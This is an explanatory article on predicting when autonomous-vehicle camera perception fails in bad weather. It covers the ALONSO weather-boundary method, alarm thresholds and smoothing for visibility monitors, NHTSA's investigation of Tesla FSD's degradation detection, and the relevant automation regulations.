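| Day | Night | 0.61 | 0.113 | 0.098 | 0.190 |

Night barely affected lane detection, although it was the worst condition for the object detectors and segmentation networks tested on ACDC. One reason may be that lane paint reflects headlights. F1 was slightly higher in fog than in clear weather, and fell most in parking lots and on urban streets. The Fréchet distance had a larger error at night than for any other change of weather or time of day, which is consistent with the distance responding to darkness even when accuracy hardly changes.

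LanePerf had the lowest average error, 0.117, but plain average confidence had an error of only 0.130 and was better on highways and at night. The two methods that correct confidence using familiar images did worse, at 0.176 and 0.183, probably because the corrections didn't suit the new conditions. Even LanePerf's error is large compared with most of the changes in F1 that the method should detect, such as the drop of 0.14 from clear weather to rain.

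Estimates from the image features alone, which contain no information about the detector's response, were worse than average confidence.

Frames without detected lanes pose a problem because either the road has no lanes or the detector has missed them all. If a whole clip has no detected lanes, there are no confidence scores to average, so Wu and colleagues set the average-confidence estimate to zero. LanePerf replaces the missing lane features with a default set learned in training, and still uses the image. The researchers shortened the clips to 50 frames so that more of them would have no detected lanes. In one clip, a car was turning where the road had no labelled lanes, and CLRNet correctly found none. LanePerf's estimate was much closer to the actual score than the zero assigned to average confidence.

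### Weather limits for one particular detector

ALONSO predicts in which weather a given detector will be accurate enough. Li and colleagues presented it in November 2026, in the same paper as the confidently mislabelled train. They edited KITTI's 7,481 labelled training images to add fog, darkness, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, each at nine intensities from 0 to 1, without changing the traffic or labels. In fog of intensity s, the camera receives a fraction exp(−0.06 · s · d) of the light from an object d metres away. Visibility at full intensity is therefore 50 metres, a third of the visibility in the thickest fog in Foggy Cityscapes.

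Combining up to three effects, but never rain with falling snow, gives 4,201 weather settings. A detector passed a setting if its F1 for vehicles, pooled over all the images, was at least 0.65.

| Detector | F1 in clear weather | F1 in fog of 0.5 and full darkness | Settings passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 (72%) |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 (54%) |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 (12%) |

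YOLO11s was the best detector in clear weather, but it was the only one to fail in half-strength fog and full darkness. RT-DETR-L passed there but failed in most other settings. A single weather limit would therefore be wrong for at least one of these detectors.

Li and colleagues estimated each detector's boundary, the line between passed and failed settings, from a limited number of tests. They then checked the estimates at settings they had left out. Pass/fail predictions were wrong in 0.95% of cases when they were based on the detector's own boundary, and in 34.50% when they were based on another detector's.

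Much of that increase comes from differences in overall accuracy. Pooling the detectors' results and shifting only the overall level for each one gave an error of 12.32% with the same number of tests and 5.22% with three times as many. The choice of detectors matters too. YOLO11s and Faster R-CNN disagree on 797 of the 4,201 settings (19%), while RT-DETR-L disagrees with them on an average of about 53%. RT-DETR-L barely meets the requirement even in clear weather, so a different requirement or set of detectors could give a very different figure from 34.50%.

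### Finding the boundary with fewer tests

With three weather effects at nine intensities each, there are 729 combinations to test. ALONSO tests a few and uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings give similar results, to estimate F1 and its uncertainty at the others. If the estimate at setting z has mean μ and standard deviation s, the probability of passing is

p_z = Φ((μ − 0.65)/s)

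where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The remaining uncertainty is

U = Σ p_z(1 − p_z)

summed over all untested settings. Each term is largest when passing and failing are equally likely. ALONSO next tests the setting expected to reduce U most, taking into account what the result would reveal about its neighbours.

In one run, the model estimated an F1 of 0.658 (standard deviation 0.078) for YOLO11s in half-strength fog and darkness of 0.875. This gave a 0.54 probability of passing, so testing under those conditions was highly informative. YOLO11s failed the test, with a measured F1 of 0.643.

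On average, ALONSO stopped after 69.3 of the 729 tests. By then, it had misclassified at most 5% of the passes and at most 5% of the failures in 188 of 190 runs. In the other two runs, it missed one of 6 failures and one of 13.

The choice of tests matters much less than testing the right detector. With equal numbers of tests, ALONSO gave 23 wrong verdicts out of 9,120, the earlier search method HiddenGems gave 26, a regular grid that became gradually finer gave 87, and random choice gave 132, which is still only 1.4%.

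### Predicting the limits for a new view

All these tests require labelled images. ALONSO predicts the boundary for a new image without labels, starting from a clear picture of the scene. A decoder, a small network trained on other images, uses the picture's DINOv2 features to estimate F1 in every combination of fog, darkness and rain. ALONSO then combines this estimate with measured results from similar-looking frames of the same drive. If engineers test the new image in a few weather settings, ALONSO uses the results to correct the remaining estimates.

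Li and colleagues tried this on 6,676 images from 40 KITTI drives. The table shows how often each method's verdict was correct in 176 weather settings not yet tested on the new image.

| Method | Tests on the new image | Correct verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average result for the drive | 0 | 66.00 |
| Decoder alone | 0 | 73.97 |
| Results from similar frames alone | 0 | 77.47 |
| ALONSO | 0 | 77.76 |
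| ALONSO with a simpler correction | 4 | 81.41 |
| ALONSO | 4 | 81.95 |

Copying results from similar frames is almost as good as the full method, whose decoder adds only 0.29 points. After four tests, ALONSO's learned correction scores 0.54 points higher than a simpler one that gives more weight to nearby weather settings. The tests need correct labels for the new image, so only the results without tests show what a car could do by itself. Without tests, ALONSO wrongly passed 22% of the settings in which the detector failed, compared with 16% after four tests.

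The researchers held out KITTI images at random, so the reference frames could include near-copies of a test image, taken just before or after it. Copying the result of the most similar frame gave the wrong verdict 24.12% of the time. When the researchers instead held out a continuous stretch of each drive, the error rose to 38.72%, slightly worse than the 37.80% from using the drive's average. They report this check only for copying, so the full method may do better, but the 77.76% probably depends heavily on having measured almost the same view.

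A boundary for a single image is also unstable. In three successive frames with fog and darkness both at 0.25, YOLO11s found two, then one, then two of the four vehicles. Its F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.40 and returned to 0.67, so it passed, failed and passed again. In half-strength fog, the result switched between pass and fail in 17% of pairs of successive frames.

The weather is artificial, and a darkened daytime image may not reproduce everything that makes a real night difficult. If a detector performs worse in real darkness than on the darkened images, ALONSO will pass unsafe settings. Li and colleagues say it is still unknown whether their boundaries hold in natural weather on a new route.

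ALONSO also needs a clear image, which a car already in fog can't take. The car would have to use one from an earlier drive along the same road, together with reference frames that engineers had labelled and tested. It must then measure the current fog, darkness and rain on the scales used for the edits. If it mistakes fog of 0.5 for 0.25, it will look up the wrong verdict even if the boundary is perfect.

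## What happens when a visibility monitor runs in a car on the road?

A monitor in a moving car scores each frame, and engineers have to decide how those scores lead to an action. They set a threshold, and the monitor flags every frame that scores above it. They then smooth the results over time so that a single odd frame has no effect. If the smoothed result stays high, the car can warn the driver, slow down, hand over control or stop.

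### From flagged frames to alarms

The threshold behind FPR95 accepts 95% of normal images, so it flags the other 5%. In an hour of good conditions, a camera that records 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames, and the monitor would wrongly flag 1,800 of them. That many false alarms would make the threshold useless on the road, although it is reasonable for comparing scores on a benchmark.

The simplest form of smoothing raises an alarm only after several flagged frames in a row. This works less well than it would if successive frames were independent, because a truck that fills the picture, or low sun at the end of a road, can raise the score for several seconds. With independent frames and a 5% chance of a flag on each, the chance of ten flags in a row would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

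Suppose the 1,800 flagged frames come in 60 runs that last three seconds on average, and each flagged frame has a 1 in 30 chance of being the last in its run. The table compares this case with one where frames are flagged independently.

| Flagged frames required in a row | Time needed | False alarms per hour, independent frames | False alarms per hour, three-second runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 1,710 | 60 |
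| 3 | 0.3 s | 4 | 56 |
| 10 | 1 s | Almost none | 44 |
| 30 | 3 s | Almost none | 22 |
| 100 | 10 s | Almost none | 2 |

With a one-second rule, someone who drives 30 hours a month would get about 1,300 false alarms in that time and might drive into dense fog once. Few drivers would still be paying attention to the alarm when the fog came.

Averaging the scores has the same weakness. If the correlation between successive frames is ρ and shrinks by a factor of ρ with each additional frame of separation, averaging n frames reduces random variation only about as much as averaging n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.9, 100 frames are equivalent to about five independent ones.

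A stricter threshold also reduces false alarms. One that accepts 99.9% of normal frames flags 36 of them an hour instead of 1,800, but it misses more bad weather, especially thin fog. Engineers can find a workable compromise only by running the monitor on long recordings of ordinary driving and counting alarms per hour, and an error predictor needs the same test. Benchmarks of separate images can't provide this count because they don't show how long each false alarm lasts.

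Many alarm systems also use two thresholds, a higher one to switch the alarm on and a lower one to switch it off. With only one threshold, a score hovering near it would make the alarm flicker on and off.

### What a delay costs

Smoothing delays real alarms as well as preventing false ones. A common method updates a running average s with each new score x:

sₜ = α · xₜ + (1 − α) · sₜ₋₁

A small α gives a steadier average that responds more slowly. Suppose a car enters a fog bank at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, and the score jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. With an alarm threshold of 0.5 and α = 0.05, the average crosses the threshold after 14 frames, when the car is 42 metres into the fog. With α = 0.01 it takes 69 frames, or 207 metres. Thinner fog takes longer to detect. With α = 0.05 and a score that rises only to 0.55, the alarm comes after 38 frames, or 114 metres.

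If the driver then takes three seconds to react, the car in the first case has travelled 132 metres before it starts to brake, and it needs another 75 metres to stop at a deceleration of 6 m/s². It would hit a stationary vehicle 150 metres inside the fog at about 94 km/h. If the alarm came one second earlier, the impact speed would be 65 km/h.

### Which action to take

A needless warning costs little, but a needless stop on a motorway can cause a crash, especially in fog, when following drivers can't see the stationary car. The threshold should therefore depend on the action. Let p be the probability that perception has failed badly, m the cost of driving on regardless, and c the cost of acting needlessly. If the action prevents the whole loss, it is worth taking when

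p · m > (1 − p) · c, or p > c/(c + m)

If m is 99 and the penalty for slowing down needlessly is 1, the car should slow down as soon as p exceeds 1%. If the penalty for stopping needlessly is 33, the car should stop only when p exceeds 25%.

This rule requires a probability of failure, which a novelty score doesn't provide. Engineers would have to use labelled recordings to convert the score into a probability, and the accuracy of that conversion depends on how well novelty predicts error. If the score predicts error only weakly, a high value could justify slowing down gently, but hardly an emergency stop.

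Slowing down also has the advantage of being gradual. A car that takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 metres to stop from 108 km/h. If its cameras can detect obstacles only 50 metres away, it can stop in time only at speeds up to about 62 km/h. A monitor that estimates this detection distance is much more useful than one that only reports fog.

### The investigation of Tesla's monitor

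The best-documented test of a visibility monitor on public roads is a US safety investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to supervise it at all times. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and alert the driver.

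On October 17, 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened a preliminary evaluation covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused a reported injury.

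NHTSA learned of these crashes through its Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driving automation. In November 2024 it sent Tesla its first questions. According to ABC News' *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*, the agency asked Tesla to describe every visual or audio warning that tells drivers the system can't cope with reduced visibility.

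On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. It must take this step before it can seek a recall, Chakraborty (2026) reports in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. The case now covered nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The alleged defect, described in 2024 as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility, had been narrowed to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver.

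The main finding in NHTSA's closing summary of the first phase, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), is that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

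A monitor that never detects the fog may be using the wrong score or too high a threshold. One that detects it too late may be smoothing too much, or may respond only once the cameras are nearly blind. NHTSA doesn't report how many crashes involved each failure, so it isn't clear which fix would have helped more.

Tesla had already changed the monitor. It began developing an update to the degradation detection system on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 28, 2023. Tesla later analysed the nine crashes and told NHTSA that the update might have affected three of them if it had been installed. Tesla did not claim that the update would have prevented those three, and its analysis suggests that the update would have made no difference in the other six.

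In the summary opening its engineering analysis (2026), NHTSA said it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it. The agency was concerned about the monitor both before and after the update. It also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

NHTSA believes crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes that happened with the system engaged.

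Nine crashes can't show how often the monitor fails, even if the count is complete. NHTSA selected them because they ended badly, so they exclude drives on which the monitor warned the driver early and the driver took over. A monitor that misses one fog bank in a thousand could have produced the same nine crashes as one that misses half. The crashes do show that the monitor failed in conditions that NHTSA considers common.

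### What NHTSA asked for in July 2026

NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the missing information in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of July 2 with 24 requests that Tesla had to answer by August 12. NHTSA asked for the monitor's true and false positives and negatives, its thresholds, and the number of training images with fog, glare or dust. It also asked for monthly mileage with FSD engaged, which would make it possible to calculate crashes per mile.

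Several of NHTSA's requests concern timing. For each condition that FSD recognises, NHTSA asked how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it first comes into view, how long it takes from first detection to an alert, and how long from an alert to disengagement. One could use these figures to repeat the fog-bank calculation above with real values. For each crash, NHTSA asked how long before impact the last visibility alert came.

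NHTSA also required Tesla to list every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause, along with any effect on missed detections. It asked why Tesla had changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and requested any studies of how well drivers still noticed the alert. A less noticeable alert makes false alarms less annoying, but it also makes an inattentive driver more likely to miss a real warning.

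NHTSA's letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle can't clear by itself. A footnote explains that wipers may clear general rain and headlights may clear darkness, so the investigation concentrates on glare, fog, dust and similar conditions. Yet night was the hardest condition for most networks tested on the ACDC dataset, even with headlights on. A monitor could satisfy NHTSA on fog and glare and still miss many of the errors that a camera system makes at night.

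### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla has published little in its own defence. It did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked for comment on the March upgrade, according to Transport Topics. On its website, Tesla describes FSD as driving for the owner, with a footnote that it requires active supervision. In public posts that NHTSA quotes, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions".

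On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also said that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation glare causes. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the tests behind this claim, and for its view on whether the capability would have helped in each crash. It could help where the sensor recorded detail that later image processing discarded, but it can't recover detail from pixels that had already reached their maximum value. It also wouldn't restore the contrast that fog or dust removes before the light reaches the lens.

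Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports Musk's argument for relying on cameras. Musk wrote to the outlet, which is sharply critical of Tesla, that ordinary radar now adds more noise than information, so cameras alone are safer. He accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed when Tesla made its decision. NHTSA has requested everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Its contents are not public, and the title doesn't show whether Tesla's engineers found that radar would have prevented crashes like these.

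The case appears to still be open in early December 2026, with no public recall, closure or answer to the July letter. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027 in this case.

Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA knows how the monitor works. Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of a submission confidential "in perpetuity", and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that another answer has no public version. In the July letter, NHTSA asked for the training data and classification thresholds of two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". This suggests that they are trained classifiers, but the letter doesn't describe their inputs or outputs. The case therefore tests whether a visibility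 monitor warned drivers in time, but it isn't evidence for or against novelty scores, softmax confidence or any other particular method.

### Other ways to enforce weather limits

A car can detect rain and stay within its operational design domain without a novelty score, by using several simpler sources of information.

| Method | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rain sensor | Water on a small patch of windshield | Fog, glare, wet roads after rain |
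| Light sensor | Brightness around the car | An unlit pedestrian on a well-lit street |
| Weather classifier | Weather categories learned from labelled images | Conditions without a category, such as smoke |
| Forecasts and weather stations | Expected or measured weather over an area | A fog bank in one valley, spray from a truck |
| Map and service area | The car's position | Anything that changes on an approved road |

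A typical rain sensor shines infrared light into the windshield at an angle. Dry glass reflects nearly all of it back to a detector, while water drops let some escape. The measurement doesn't depend on what the street looks like, so an unfamiliar city doesn't affect it. A weather classifier uses the camera and can distinguish more conditions, but its categories are often unclear, like those of BDD100K.

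Sun glare is partly predictable. A car can use its location and the time to calculate the sun's height and direction, then compare them with the direction of the road. It could then slow down before a bend that will turn its cameras towards a low sun. This avoids waiting for the image to deteriorate, but it causes false alarms when clouds or buildings block the sun.

For unfamiliar cities, a service area works better than any score. Engineers test the system on certain streets, mark them on a map and prevent the car from driving itself elsewhere. Satellite positioning shows whether the car is inside the boundary, so no one has to decide how unfamiliar a street looks. But the company has to test every new area before opening it, even those where perception would have worked well.

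Like a novelty score, all these methods recognise conditions rather than errors, so they can't detect when perception fails in rain that is within the limits. The limits also have to suit the particular network, as the ALONSO tests showed.

### What the rules require

How much a system has to detect depends on who is responsible for watching the road. Under SAE J3016, which defines levels of driving automation, a driver using a partial system such as FSD must supervise it constantly and recognise when it can't handle the conditions. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching, so the system must detect that it is about to leave its design domain and ask the driver to take over in time. At Level 4, it must also bring the car to a safe state if nobody takes over.

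UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, makes the Level 3 principle law in the countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. It covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. The system must recognise every situation in which it has to return control to the driver. The regulation counts bad weather as an unplanned event, so the system must request a handover as soon as it detects it. Manufacturers also need a strategy for conditions that shorten the sensors' range, such as having the car slow down or return control to the driver.

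If the driver doesn't respond, the car may begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre no earlier than ten seconds after the takeover request, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows, the car travels 361 metres in those ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at that limit. The system has to keep driving safely for much of that distance, so it can't wait until fog has blinded its sensors to request a takeover. It needs either an early warning or sensors that keep working in fog.

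The regulation doesn't set a minimum detection rate for fog or a maximum number of false alarms. NHTSA has no such figure to apply in its investigation of Tesla either. The agency is relying on its general power to investigate safety defects, and neither of the March 2026 documents cites a required detection rate or warning time.

California licensed Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, in 2023 with documented limits. It could drive only on certain highways, in daylight and at up to 40 miles per hour (64 km/h), a low speed that shortened the distance it needed to stop. The permit excluded construction zones, flooded roads, heavy rain and heavy fog, but California's announcement gave no figure for how much rain or fog counts as heavy. Mercedes combined cameras with radar, lidar and a detailed map, and added a sensor in the wheel well that detects a wet road.
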